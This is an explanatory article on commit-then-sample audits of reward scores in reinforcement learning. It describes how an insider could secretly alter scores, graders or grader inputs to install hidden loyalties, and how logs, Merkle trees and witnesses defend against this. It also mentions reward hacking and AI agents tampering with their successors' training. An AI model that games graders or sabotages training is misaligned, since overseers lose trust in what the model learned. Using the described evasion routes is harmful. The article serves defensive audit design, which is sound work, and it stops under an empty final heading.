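# Commit-then-sample spot checks of reward scores in reinforcement learning runs

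## What is being checked, and against whom

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, and the training software adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. Developers use this method on language models that have already learned to predict text, to teach them to solve mathematics problems, write software or operate a computer. The scores shape the model's behavior, but a large run produces millions of them, far more than any team could read.

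A commit-then-sample spot check is an audit of the reward scores used in training. While training runs, the developer commits to a record of what the grader received and returned for every attempt. An outside auditor then draws a random sample of the records, reruns the grader on them and compares the results with the recorded scores. The check is meant to catch someone inside the developer who secretly changes scores and thereby changes the model.

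### From an episode to a change in the weights

An episode is one attempt by the model at a task during training, from prompt to final output. On a mathematics problem, it may be a page of reasoning and an answer; on a software task, it can include a long series of commands and their results. The training system passes all or part of the episode to the grader, which returns a number called the reward score.

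Some graders are ordinary programs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model of that name, using a grader that compares final answers to math problems with known solutions and runs code against prepared tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that uses only checks of this sort, out of concern that noise from a learned grader could swamp the training signal.

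Many ordinary requests have no answer key, so DeepSeek trained two reward models, neural networks that output a score, to judge responses to them. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. A developer can also have a general-purpose language model score responses using written instructions. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) does this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, which judges each criterion on a task's checklist. The reward score is the weighted share of criteria met, minus penalties, with a minimum of zero.

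A raw score is not yet an instruction for changing the model, since 0.6 might be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. The training software therefore converts scores into advantages. An advantage sets how strongly an episode pushes the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behavior) and in which direction. DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each question 16 times and compares each score with the others in its group:

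advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. DeepSeek's formula also limits how much a single update can gain by changing an output's probability, and adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

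If someone changes the score of one wrong attempt from 0 to 1, its advantage jumps from −0.58 to about +1.48, so training encourages an output that it should have discouraged. The other fifteen advantages also change, because the mean and standard deviation are different. The real successes drop to +1.48 and the remaining failures to −0.67. The change is larger in a group where every attempt failed, which normally has no effect on training because no attempt did better than another. One false success among the 16 would receive an advantage of about +3.87, more than twice what a real success received in the first example.

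### Three ways to substitute a score

Before the run, the developer tells the auditor which grader it will use, including its weights, instructions and input format, and which parts of each episode that grader will receive. These are the declared grader and the declared input, and the audit checks training scores against them. A substitution is any case where the score used in training differs from the score the declared grader gives on the declared input. It can happen in three places.

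The simplest case is an altered score. The declared grader runs properly and returns 0, but a line of code between the grader and the advantage calculation changes the 0 to a 1. The grader and the episode both look normal.

Someone could also swap the grader. A reward model with slightly different weights, or a language-model grader with an edited instruction, might favor answers that flatter a particular company. Even a change that looks routine can affect training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares calling a language-model grader once for each criterion with calling it once for the whole list. The single call made tied scores more common in seven of eight settings, and in all eight it left more groups with uniform scores, which provide no advantages to learn from. Models trained with the single call did better on average in only 6 of 16 matched comparisons. If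 a declaration names the grading model but omits how the developer calls it, someone could therefore change how answers are graded without contradicting the declaration.

The remaining route is to keep the declared grader but change its input, for example by adding a sentence asserting that the answer is correct or by cutting an incriminating passage from the episode. An auditor cannot work out the proper input from the episode alone, because developers differ in what they give the grader. DeepSeek's helpfulness model evaluated only the final summary of a response, while its safety model evaluated the entire response, including the reasoning. Both choices are legitimate, but the developer has to declare them.

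A score can be undeserved without having been substituted. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case from tests of its training monitors in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepts it. This is reward hacking, the exploitation of a grader's weaknesses. The score is wrong, but the grader did produce it, so running the grader again would confirm it.

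### The insider

The audit assumes that the attacker is an insider, meaning a person or group at the developer with enough access to alter scores, graders or logs. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe several possible insiders in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret modifications to AI systems. An employee might work for a foreign intelligence service, or act out of ideology or a personal grievance. Engineers who work on training have direct access to the pipeline and attract less attention than executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne consider insider attacks moderately likely and attacks by states most likely, though the categories overlap when a state recruits staff. They also list AI agents with goals of their own, which might tamper with the training of their successors. An agent with an engineer's permissions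 would pose the same problem for this audit as the engineer.

Outsiders can plant text on the public internet and hope that a developer trains on it. The later stages of training are harder to reach from outside because they draw mostly on private data, and Banerjee and Aarne conclude that most attacks on those stages need internal access. They focus mainly on poisoned training data. Changing reward scores is a related attack, but it doesn't require the attacker to write any suspicious text. The model produces the episodes, and the insider only decides which ones get rewarded.

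The insider might want a model with a hidden goal. In one version, which the literature calls a secret loyalty, the model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organization but otherwise behaves normally. Such a model could be very valuable to whoever controls it, particularly if governments or other companies rely on it.

Testing the finished model may not reveal the hidden goal. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts in favor of one politician, but only when the user already held views that leaned that way. The behavior appeared in about 70% of test conversations designed to trigger it. The researchers then tried five standard probes, such as asking the model about its loyalties or writing the beginning of its answer for it. The probes found nothing when the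 auditor did not know which politician was involved, even if the auditor knew the triggering condition. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best probe succeeded in 17% of attempts. A language model that read samples of the training data did pick out poisoned examples.

This is a reason to inspect training as well as the trained model. Lamerton and Roger trained their models on written example conversations rather than with reinforcement learning, so their work is not evidence that altered reward scores can install the same loyalty.

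Developers' own security commitments have not always covered threats from insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) is its public framework for managing risks from its models. In May 2025, the company amended it to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for models above certain capability thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

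A cautious auditor assumes that the insider can do nearly anything. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for auditing companies that fine-tune models for clients, assumes that the audited company controls the whole computation and may forge any record. The only limits are that the company cannot defeat the cryptography or predict which records the auditor will choose. The paper also assumes that the auditor is honest. The same assumptions suit an audit of reward scores, and most of the design work goes into making sure the insider cannot predict which records will be chosen.

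### Commit, seal, draw, replay

The cryptography relies on hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string, or recover a file from its string unless they could have guessed the file.

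A commitment uses a hash to fix data without revealing it. The developer takes a record, attaches a long random number called a salt, and publishes the hash of the two together. The salt is needed because reward scores are easy to guess. If the hash covered only a 0 or a 1, anyone could hash both values and see which one matched the published hash. To open the commitment, the developer gives the auditor the record and the salt, and the auditor recomputes the hash. If anyone has edited the record since the commitment, the new hash won't match the published one.

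With these tools the audit runs in four steps:

1. **Commit.** During the run, the developer records each episode's grader input and score and commits to the record. A Merkle root, a single hash that covers a long list of records, keeps the published part short.
2. **Seal.** The auditor confirms that it has received the final commitment. From that moment it accepts no change to the log.
3. **Draw.** The auditor obtains a random value that did not exist at the time of the seal and uses it to pick episodes.
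4. **Replay.** The developer opens the picked records. The auditor checks them against the commitment, runs the declared grader and compares its scores with those in the log.

Xia and colleagues also commit first and sample afterwards, but they check the individual steps of a fine-tuning job. They credit the idea to earlier systems such as VeriML, from 2021. Their design takes its random value from the first output that a public randomness service issues after the commitment, though the prototype generated its randomness locally. In a random audit on a model with 7 billion parameters, the prototype caught a false report about the size of a weight update.

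To see why the order matters, suppose a run has ten episodes and an insider has changed the scores of episodes 3 and 7 from 0 to 1.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared grader's score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score used in training | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The developer commits to the bottom row, and the auditor seals it before drawing three episodes at random. Of the 120 possible samples of three, 56 miss both altered episodes, so the auditor has a 64 in 120 chance, about 53%, of finding at least one substitution. The insider cannot improve their odds of avoiding detection once the log is sealed.

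Now suppose the auditor announces the sample, episodes 2, 7 and 9, before the developer commits. The insider changes the logged score of episode 7 back to 0 and leaves episode 3 alone. The developer commits, the auditor replays the three episodes, and every score matches. The chance of detection falls to zero, as it would for any other sample announced this early. A commitment without a seal has the same problem, because the insider can wait for the draw, report a clerical error and submit a corrected log. If the sample is known before training starts, the insider can tamper only with episodes outside it and doesn't have to falsify the log.

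Committing the log before drawing the sample still leaves the insider one way to cheat, which is to record false scores from the start. The log could record 0 for episodes 3 and 7 while training uses 1, and every replay would then match. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes the general point that linked hashes and exact replay can establish that nobody altered a reinforcement learning record afterwards, but not that the claimed training process produced it. The auditor needs separate evidence that ties the committed log to the model's weights.

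### Two accidents with grader inputs

Two leading developers have disclosed cases of changed inputs in their own large runs. Both cases were mistakes rather than sabotage, and both involved the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Developers read this text for signs of misbehavior, and many try to keep it away from graders because a model that is rewarded or penalized for its visible reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, regardless of what it does next.

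Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The code sometimes included preference models, which are learned graders. The error was confined to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company does not know how much the exposure changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

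OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in May 2026. Language-model graders had access to chains of thought during part of the training of several models, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety group that saw an early draft of OpenAI's post. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, but the reviewers could not tell whether that is a share of the whole run or only of the portion with the fault. OpenAI found the problem by scanning past runs with a tool it had built to detect such exposure.

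A replay probably would not have caught either error if it only reran the grader on the logged input. An accurate log would have contained the chain of thought, because the grader received it. The same grader would have returned the same score on the same input, and the auditor would have recorded a match.

Rerunning the grader on the proper input, without the chain of thought, might not have helped much either. Redwood Research notes that in OpenAI's tests, access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, so most of the replayed scores could have matched the originals or differed by no more than the grader's ordinary variation. The reviewers point out that an influence too weak for those tests to detect might still change a model over a very large amount of training.

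So the auditor has to check the input itself, by rebuilding from the episode what the grader should have received and comparing that with what the log shows it did receive. This can take little work. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, also from Redwood Research, argues that reading 100 random samples of the exact grader input would probably have exposed the 8% error, provided that the reader knew to look for chains of thought. About eight of the samples would have contained one. The paper also suggests an automated test, in which the developer changes only the chain of thought in a sample of episodes and checks whether the score changes.

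The same article describes an earlier fault in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, most of them near the end of the run. A check of 100 random samples would almost certainly have missed it.

### A run of 5 million episodes

Percentages like these are easier to judge against a run of definite size, such as a hypothetical run of 5 million episodes with one reward score each. That size is realistic, since DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, for 10,400 steps of 512 episodes each, or about 5.3 million episodes in total. In the more recent *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers audited their own training traces every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 environments in each round. They searched every session automatically for signs of trouble, but reconstructed the graded work only for the three best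 sessions in each environment.

The substitution rate, *p*, is the share of a run's episodes with substituted scores. In the 5-million-episode run, an error as widespread as Anthropic's would affect 400,000 episodes, one at OpenAI's rate would affect 75,000, and one at 0.01% would affect 500. For a bug, *p* depends on how often the faulty code runs, but an insider chooses *p* and has strong reason to pick the smallest value that still changes the model.

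## What to record for each episode and how to commit to it

The auditor may sample an episode months after it was graded, when the training machines have moved on to other work. The log therefore has to contain everything needed to repeat the grading and show where the episode belonged in the run. Many developers already keep a similar log for debugging. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook drawn from runs on one or a few GPUs, recommends one line per episode with the model's full output, its tool calls, each component of the score and the version of the reward code. Verma's log is meant to catch models that exploit their rewards, but an audit aimed at insiders needs a stricter record because the person writing the log may be the attacker.

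### The fields of a record

| Field | Cheat it blocks |
|---|---|
| Episode and group number | Leaving an altered episode out of the log, or moving it to another group to change its advantage |
| Training step | Backdating an episode to a step when a different grader applied |
| Hash of the policy checkpoint (the version of the model that made the attempt) | Passing off text from a person or another model as the model's own attempt |
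| Prompt | Training on tasks outside the declared set |
| Full transcript | Hiding that the grader saw only part of the episode, or saw something extra |
| Exact grader input | Adding a sentence that vouches for the answer, or supplying a false answer key |
| Hashes of the grader's weights and instructions | Swapping the grader or editing its instructions |
| Random seeds | Rerunning the grader until it gives the desired score |
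| Software version | Changing the code that extracts the answer or calls the grader |
| Raw score | Changing the number after grading |

The group number should be recorded because an episode's effect on training depends on the other scores in its group. In the earlier example, a score of 1 had an advantage of +1.73 in a group with four successes out of 16, and +3.87 in a group with one. An insider who moves a success into a group with fewer successes can more than double its effect without changing any score. Group numbers also expose missing records, since a run with 512 episodes per step in groups of 16 should have 32 full groups at every step. If the training software discards some episodes, such as groups in which every attempt got the same score, the log should keep them and mark them as discarded. Otherwise an insider could explain any missing record as a routine discard.

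The transcript and the grader input need separate fields because they often differ. Verma notes that the reward function in veRL, an open-source framework for this kind of training, often receives only the model's output text and the reference answer. Developers therefore write extra code to extract tool calls and search results from the text. The developer should save the input when the software calls the grader, because an input rebuilt later shows only what the grader should have received.

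The saved input includes the answer key, if there is one. An insider who replaces a question's key can get a wrong answer marked correct, and a replay with the false key would return the same score. To catch this, the auditor compares the key with a task set that the developer committed before the run. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking AI training, similarly requires separate Merkle roots for the initial model and the dataset to be published before training starts. Its task description specifies the random seeds, the data order and the numerical precision.

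Grading seeds also need to be fixed early. Suppose a language-model grader accepts a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, depending on its random seed. An insider who tries 60 seeds has a 95% chance of getting at least one pass. If the insider logs only a seed that passed, the replay will reproduce the pass. The developer can prevent this by committing to one master seed before the run and deriving each grading seed from it and the episode number. The auditor repeats the derivation and rejects any other seed.

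A version number doesn't reliably identify software, because someone can change the code without changing the number. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose recording the code commit, a hash of the container image (the packaged software environment), the versions of critical libraries, and the type of processor with its drivers. The paper presents a design and an evaluation plan but no results. Verma gives a practical reason to record this much detail. A tool for speeding up text generation had about 28% of its proposed tokens accepted in one run, but only 0.05% when Verma later ran the same model with a newer software stack. Verma could not isolate the cause because the original launch settings were not fully recoverable, so the exact launch command belongs in the record too.

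The recorded score should be the number the grader returned, before any scaling. If it combines several parts, such as correctness and a length penalty, the record should list each part so that a checker who finds a mismatch can see which part changed.

A developer that grades with another company's hosted model can't hash the model's weights. It can record only the model name and version that the provider reports, and the provider might change the model behind that name. The auditor therefore has weaker evidence about the declared grader.

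A record doesn't have to contain all of these fields in full. The 16 attempts in a group share a prompt, and millions of episodes may share a grader, so each record can hold a hash that points to a single stored copy of the prompt or grader.

### Missing and unchecked fields

Xia and colleagues tested what happens when a record leaves something out. Each record in their system covers one step of fine-tuning. It includes hashes that bind it to the agreed specification, the model's state before and after the step, the batch of data and the previous record's commitment.

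The researchers removed individual bindings to see what would fail. Without the hash of the specification, someone could swap the base model undetected. Without the link to the batch, data outside the committed set got through, and without the checkpoint binding, someone could forge the checkpoint for the last block of steps. These were small supplementary tests on fine-tuning, so they don't measure how often the same attacks would work in a reinforcement learning run. But the three bindings correspond closely to fields in a reward record, namely the hash of the declared grader, the prompt and grader input, and the hash of the policy checkpoint.

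Recording a hash is also useless if nobody checks it. In another test, Xia and colleagues planted a fabricated update at step 7 of a 20-step job. An earlier version of their checking software accepted two forged pieces of evidence because it did not require replaying the steps leading up to the sampled one. The corrected version rejected both and accepted all five honest controls. In a reward audit, the auditor should therefore compare every hash in an opened record with an independently obtained value, such as the grader hash from the developer's original declaration.

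The developer and auditor must also agree on how to turn a record into bytes. A score written as 0.5 in one place and 0.50 in another gives two different hashes, so an unaltered record would look altered. The agreed format has to fix the order of the fields, the way numbers are written, the length of each field and what each hash covers. *Auditability Is Not One Property* compares weight updates using a special hash that covers only the step number, the gradient (the computed direction of the update) and the checkpoints before and after. This hash leaves out bookkeeping such as the previous record's hash, so two identical updates can have the same hash even if the log entries around them differ.

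### Building a Merkle tree

Publishing a separate hash for each of 5 million records would work, but it would take 160 megabytes, and the auditor would have to keep the whole list. A Merkle tree reduces the published part to 32 bytes. With eight records, the tree looks like this:

```
                     root
               /              \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
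      h12       h34        h56       h78
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The developer builds it from the bottom:

1. Attach a random salt to each record and hash the two together. This gives h1 to h8.
2. Hash neighboring results in pairs. The hash of h1 and h2 is h12, and the same step gives h34, h56 and h78.
3. Hash those in pairs to get h1234 and h5678.
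4. Hash the last two together to get the root, and publish it.

Suppose the auditor asks for record 6. The developer hands over the record, its salt and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor hashes the record with its salt to get h6, combines h5 with h6 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with the result. If the final value equals the sealed root, record 6 is what the developer committed to. The auditor learns nothing about the other seven records beyond the three hashes.

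If an insider changed the score in record 6 after the commitment, h6 would change, and so would h56, h5678 and the root. To hide the change, the insider would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

The record's position determines whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right, so the developer can't answer a request for record 6 with record 5. The auditor also needs to know how many records the tree contains, so the developer should publish the count with the root. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs of website security certificates and includes a verification procedure that rejects any position beyond the end of the tree.

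Their specification also puts a byte with the value 0 in front of each record before hashing it, and a byte with the value 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could take the 64 bytes that make up h5 and h6 and present them as a single record. Hashing that record would give h56, and the rest of the proof would lead to the genuine root.

Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so eight records need three hashes. A tree with 22 levels below the root holds about 4.2 million records and one with 23 holds about 8.4 million, so a run of 5 million episodes needs at most 23 hashes per opening, or 736 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A thousand openings would need at most 736 kilobytes of hashes, which is very little compared with the transcripts. If the 16 records of a group sit together under one branch, verifying the whole group takes at most 19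 hashes.

Other structures offer little advantage here. In a tree where each node has B branches instead of two, a proof must include B − 1 hashes at every level (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026, *TensorCommitments*). With 64 branches, a proof for 5 million records would have only four levels but 252 hashes, or about 8 kilobytes. Verkle trees, which replace the hashes with a more elaborate kind of commitment, have shorter proofs, but in Baser and colleagues' tests on about 17 million entries, they took roughly a hundred times as long to build as Merkle trees.

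A log can also use a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the previous one. A chain fixes the order of the records, but proving that the final hash covers an early record may require every later link. Xia and colleagues include both the final hash of a chain and a Merkle root in their seal.

### Why each record needs its own salt

Opening record 6 also reveals h5, which may cover another attempt at the same question. Without the salt, if the task asks only for a yes or no, an auditor who knew the other fields could try the few possible combinations of answer and score until one matched h5.

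Each record needs its own salt, because opening any record would reveal a salt shared by the whole run. Xia and colleagues specify random 256-bit salts, which would take up 160 megabytes for 5 million records. Their prototype used public salts during development, so they claim no secrecy for it.

Salts also let the developer open part of a record. They can hash each field with its own salt and combine the hashes in a small tree, whose root becomes the record's entry in the main tree. The auditor can then check the score and the grader hash without seeing the prompt. With ten fields, the small tree adds at most four hashes, or 128 bytes, to the proof for one field.

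### One commitment per step or one per run

A developer could build a single tree when training ends, or publish a root after every training step. With 512 episodes per step, the second option would produce 9,766 roots for the 5-million-episode run.

| | One root per run | One root per step |
|---|---|---|
| Records an insider can still rewrite | All records so far, until the run ends | Up to 512, until the step's root goes out |
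| Size of the published roots | 32 bytes | About 313 kilobytes |
| Hashes needed to open a record | Up to 23 | 9 to reach the step's root |

If the company commits to the log with a single root at the end of the run, an insider can wait to decide what to log. Suppose the insider gives a failed attempt a score of 1 at step 2,000 and records the 1. If the company announces an audit at step 8,000, the insider can change the entry back to 0, and the replay will match. Committing at every step forces the insider to choose within minutes which score to log. A replay can expose the tampering if they log the score used in training, but if they log the declared grader's score, only a separate check of what training used can expose it.

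Hashing at every step protects the record during the run only if each hash leaves the developer's control at that step. If the hashes stay on the company's servers until the end of the run, the developer can change the record and recompute them. In Xia and colleagues' design, the auditor's acknowledgment of the log rules out later changes, but it comes only after the last step. A developer that wants protection during the run should send each root hash to the auditor, ideally before the next weight update.

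Committing to a record adds little time to each step. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters, committing to a record of about 200 bytes took 0.079 milliseconds per step, or about 0.002% of the step's duration. Hashing the state of the model being trained added at most 0.74%. They trained only a small set of added weights, so hashing the full weights of a large model would take longer.

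The records take far more space than the commitments, and the same amount on either schedule. If a record averages 50 kilobytes, roughly 8,000 words of text, the run produces 250 gigabytes. Episodes with long tool outputs could be much larger. Verma suggests logging only a sample of training episodes when the volume gets too high, and keeping short digests of tool responses, which are both sensible for debugging but would undermine this audit. An auditor can't replay an episode that the developer didn't save, and an insider could arrange for the altered episodes not to be saved. The developer needs to keep the full text at least until the audit ends.

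### Conflicting roots

A root proves that a set of records has not changed since the developer produced the root, but not that everyone received the same root. Suppose an insider keeps two logs, a clean one with the declared grader's scores and a true one with the scores used in training. The auditor gets the root of the clean log, and every replay matches. The company's security team gets the root of the true log and confirms that it agrees with the training system. Both checks pass even though the two groups examined different records, a situation security engineers call a split view.

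Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in logs of website certificates. Different people can see inconsistent versions of a misbehaving log, so they treat the log as a trusted third party in their specification and leave the remedy to other work.

If only two or three parties rely on the root, they can compare their copies. If there are more recipients, or someone might dispute the root years later, the developer can publish it in an append-only log checked by witnesses. A witness is an independent server that stores the latest root it has seen from a log. When the log grows, the witness requests proof that the new tree contains the old one unchanged, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid.

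The eight-record tree shows how that proof works. After four records, the root was h1234. After eight, the developer sends the witness the new root and h5678. The witness combines its saved h1234 with h5678 and checks that the result is the new root. If someone had altered record 3 in the meantime, the result would not match. For a tree of 5 million records, such a proof needs at most 24 hashes, by Laurie and colleagues' formula.

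*tlog cosignature*, a specification for witness signatures, defines a signature to mean that, as of a stated time, the signed root was that of the largest consistent tree the witness had observed for that log. The time lets an auditor date the commitment without relying on the developer's clock. A timestamp and signature take up 72 bytes, or about 0.7 megabytes per witness if the developer publishes a root at each of the 9,766 steps. The developer can attach extra lines to a published root, but witnesses do not vouch for them, so a declaration of the grader should go into the tree as its own record.

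A witness's signature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness, so split views may still exist, as one contributor points out on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project for logging software signatures. The first signature is especially weak because the witness has no earlier root to compare, so witnesses should start watching at the first step of the run. Another post on the list explains that if two parties trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, the log's operator can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing.

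The auditor and the other recipients should therefore agree on one list of witnesses and on how many signatures they require. If they list five witnesses and require three signatures, any two sets of three share at least one witness, and an honest witness won't sign two conflicting trees. But if the only shared witness is dishonest, it could sign both. If they require four signatures, any two sets share at least three witnesses, so a split view would need three dishonest witnesses. However, two witnesses going offline would then delay the seal.

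Developers could build on existing systems. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda points to the checksum database for the Go programming language, in which Google logs a hash of every version of every software module it observes. Witness services are less mature. The site transparency.dev, which covers such logs, lists test witnesses and describes the production version as still in preparation. A blockchain can also give everyone the same root. *OVIG* uses one but keeps the models and training data off it.

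### What leaves the company

The roots and witness signatures can be public because they reveal nothing about the contents of the records. They may still reveal business information, since a root published after each step shows how fast the run is progressing and a record count shows how large it is. A developer can hide the pace by publishing on a fixed schedule, such as once an hour, whether or not anything has happened. An hourly schedule gives an insider up to an hour to rewrite recent records, unless the auditor privately receives the roots in between.

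For sampled records, the sensitivity depends on the field. The following division is a reasonable starting point:

| Material | Where the auditor examines it |
|---|---|
| Roots, record counts, timestamps and witness signatures | Anywhere |
| Episode and group numbers, steps, seeds, scores, and hashes of graders and checkpoints | The auditor's own office, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Prompts, answer keys, transcripts and grader inputs | On site, unless the developer agrees to release them |
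| Weights of a private grader or of the model in training | On site |

With the first two kinds of material, the auditor can verify openings, look for missing episodes and confirm that each record names the declared grader. Replaying a score requires the grader and its full input. If the grader is a short program and the tasks come from a public dataset, the developer may be willing to send both with the sampled transcripts. A reward model that the developer trained itself will usually have to stay on its premises, as will valuable tasks and their answer keys, and prompts that contain users' conversations.

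Checking one record can also expose others. Xia and colleagues note that a replay may reveal training steps outside the sample, because the auditor has to start from an earlier checkpoint. In a reward audit, recomputing one episode's advantage requires the scores of the other 15 attempts in its group. If each field has its own salt, the developer can reveal those scores without revealing the transcripts.

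A developer could in principle avoid these disclosures with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Xia and colleagues list what such a proof would have to cover in their system but have not built one. According to Baser and colleagues, existing systems need minutes of computation to prove a single query to a large language model. An on-site visit is more practical for a private grader.

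Even in an on-site audit, the auditor should not rely on the developer's software to verify the hashes, because an insider could make it report a match every time. The auditor should bring the sealed root and its own verification program, and run the program on an isolated machine it has inspected. It can then copy the sampled records and the grader onto that machine, check the grader's hash against the declaration, and replay the scores. Only the results need to leave the building: which openings verified, which scores matched and how large any differences were.

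If a record contains personal data, the developer may have to delete it before the audit. The developer can erase the record's text and salt but keep its hash, so auditors can still verify the rest of the tree. But nobody can replay that episode afterwards, and an insider could use a deletion request to get rid of an altered record. The developer should log each deletion with its date and reason, and commit to that entry as it does to an episode.

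## Checking that the committed log is the one the training used

A developer can commit to a log, let an auditor draw a fair sample from it and pass every replay, yet still have trained the model on different scores. Financial auditors face the same problem when a company leaves debts off its books. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling for auditors of US public companies, warns that confirming recorded debts can't be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones. A larger sample doesn't help, because the missing entries can't be selected.

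In the simplest case, the reward log holds the declared grader's scores, but the insider's code passes different scores to the optimizer, the part of the training software that changes the weights.

Verma divides a training step into six stages, from picking prompts to updating the weights, and grading is the third. An insider can interfere after the honest scores are logged, by adding or dropping episodes or by changing how scores turn into advantages. An auditor can catch some of this across the whole run with simple arithmetic, but has to repeat some of the training to catch a carefully kept second log.

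### Counting the episodes in each update

Suppose an insider adds a 33rd group to the batch at step 2,000 and leaves it out of the log. The log still contains the declared 32 groups of 16, so it looks complete. The auditor needs counts from outside the log, such as the number of episodes the optimizer processed, the number the generation servers produced and the number of calls to the grader. At every step, these should satisfy:

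episodes generated = episodes trained on + episodes discarded + episodes that failed

Failed episodes are those the software could not finish or score, perhaps because a tool crashed. Any episodes the software holds over for a later step need their own entry. Here the optimizer would have processed 528 episodes, but the log contains 512, so 16 are missing from the log.

The counts of grader calls have to be exact and separate for each purpose. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run that sampled eight attempts per prompt and made an estimated 199,662 calls to the grader, a program verifier. That number isn't a multiple of eight, so an auditor could not match it to full groups of attempts without knowing how many calls were for something else, such as the validation tests run every five steps.

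An insider with access to the optimizer's code can make it report 512. Changing the generation and grading counts as well is harder, particularly if other teams run those servers. But the insider can keep every count correct by replacing an altered episode in the log with an invented one. Counting won't expose that swap, but repeating the training step can.

### Discarded groups

If the training software filters out groups of answers that all received the same score, an insider can misuse the filter to steer training without changing any score. For example, they could discard groups in which answers critical of a certain politician scored well. The developer should declare the filter before the run, and the auditor should apply it to the committed scores of every group, including those the software kept.

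Discards that depend on a timeout or an engineer's judgment are harder to check than those that follow a rule such as "discard the group if all 16 scores are equal". The log should therefore give a reason for each discard, and the auditor should look into any reason that becomes unusually common.

Discarded groups also have to remain eligible for replay. Suppose only one of 16 attempts succeeds, and the insider doesn't want the model to learn from it. If the insider changes its score to 0, all 16 scores are equal, so the filter discards the group as declared. If the auditor draws only from episodes used in training, nobody will replay that score.

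### A Merkle tree that carries totals

An ordinary Merkle tree lets the developer prove that a record is present, but not how many other records there are or what they add up to. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solve this by storing at each node a summary of the records below it and including that summary in the hashes. If a record carries a "discarded" flag, so does every node above it. To list all discarded episodes, the developer opens the flagged branches. The auditor checks that every unopened branch has no flag, and so would notice if the developer left a flagged record off the list.

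The summary can also be a total. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes a tree that Maxwell and Todd designed for cryptocurrency exchanges. Each node stores the sum of the customer balances below it, so the root commits the exchange to the total it owes. In a reward log, each node could hold a record count and a score total. A group of 16 records with four successes would have a count of 16 and a total of 4, and the root for the step might have a count of 512 and a total of 143.

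The auditor can compare that total with the total leaving the grader and the total entering the optimizer. If the grader's total is 143, the log's is 143 and the optimizer's is 163, someone has added 20 points after logging. If the log's total is also 163, the points were added between the grader and the log. Developers usually watch the average reward at each step, which would be 0.318 here instead of 0.279, so the insider would have to falsify that display too. Storing the counts and totals at 8 bytes each would raise the longest proof for the 5-million-episode run from 736 bytes to about 1,100.

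Totals can hide changes that cancel out. Summa's *Attack Vectors*, a set of security notes on trees of this kind, describes an exchange that lowers its apparent debts by adding customers with negative balances. One record with a score of −20 could offset 20 false successes, so the total would still match the grader's. Checking that every value falls within an allowed range prevents this. If penalties can make genuine scores negative, the tree should carry separate totals for positive and negative scores.

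Mohamed and Karame also point out that an omission is detected only if the affected customer checks, and a customer who is colluding with the exchange won't. An episode has no customer who could check. Their remedy is to have customers sign every change to their own entries. A developer could similarly have the grading servers sign each score with a key that the training team doesn't hold. This would stop an engineer who controls only the training code, but not one who also controls the grading servers.

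### Invented episodes

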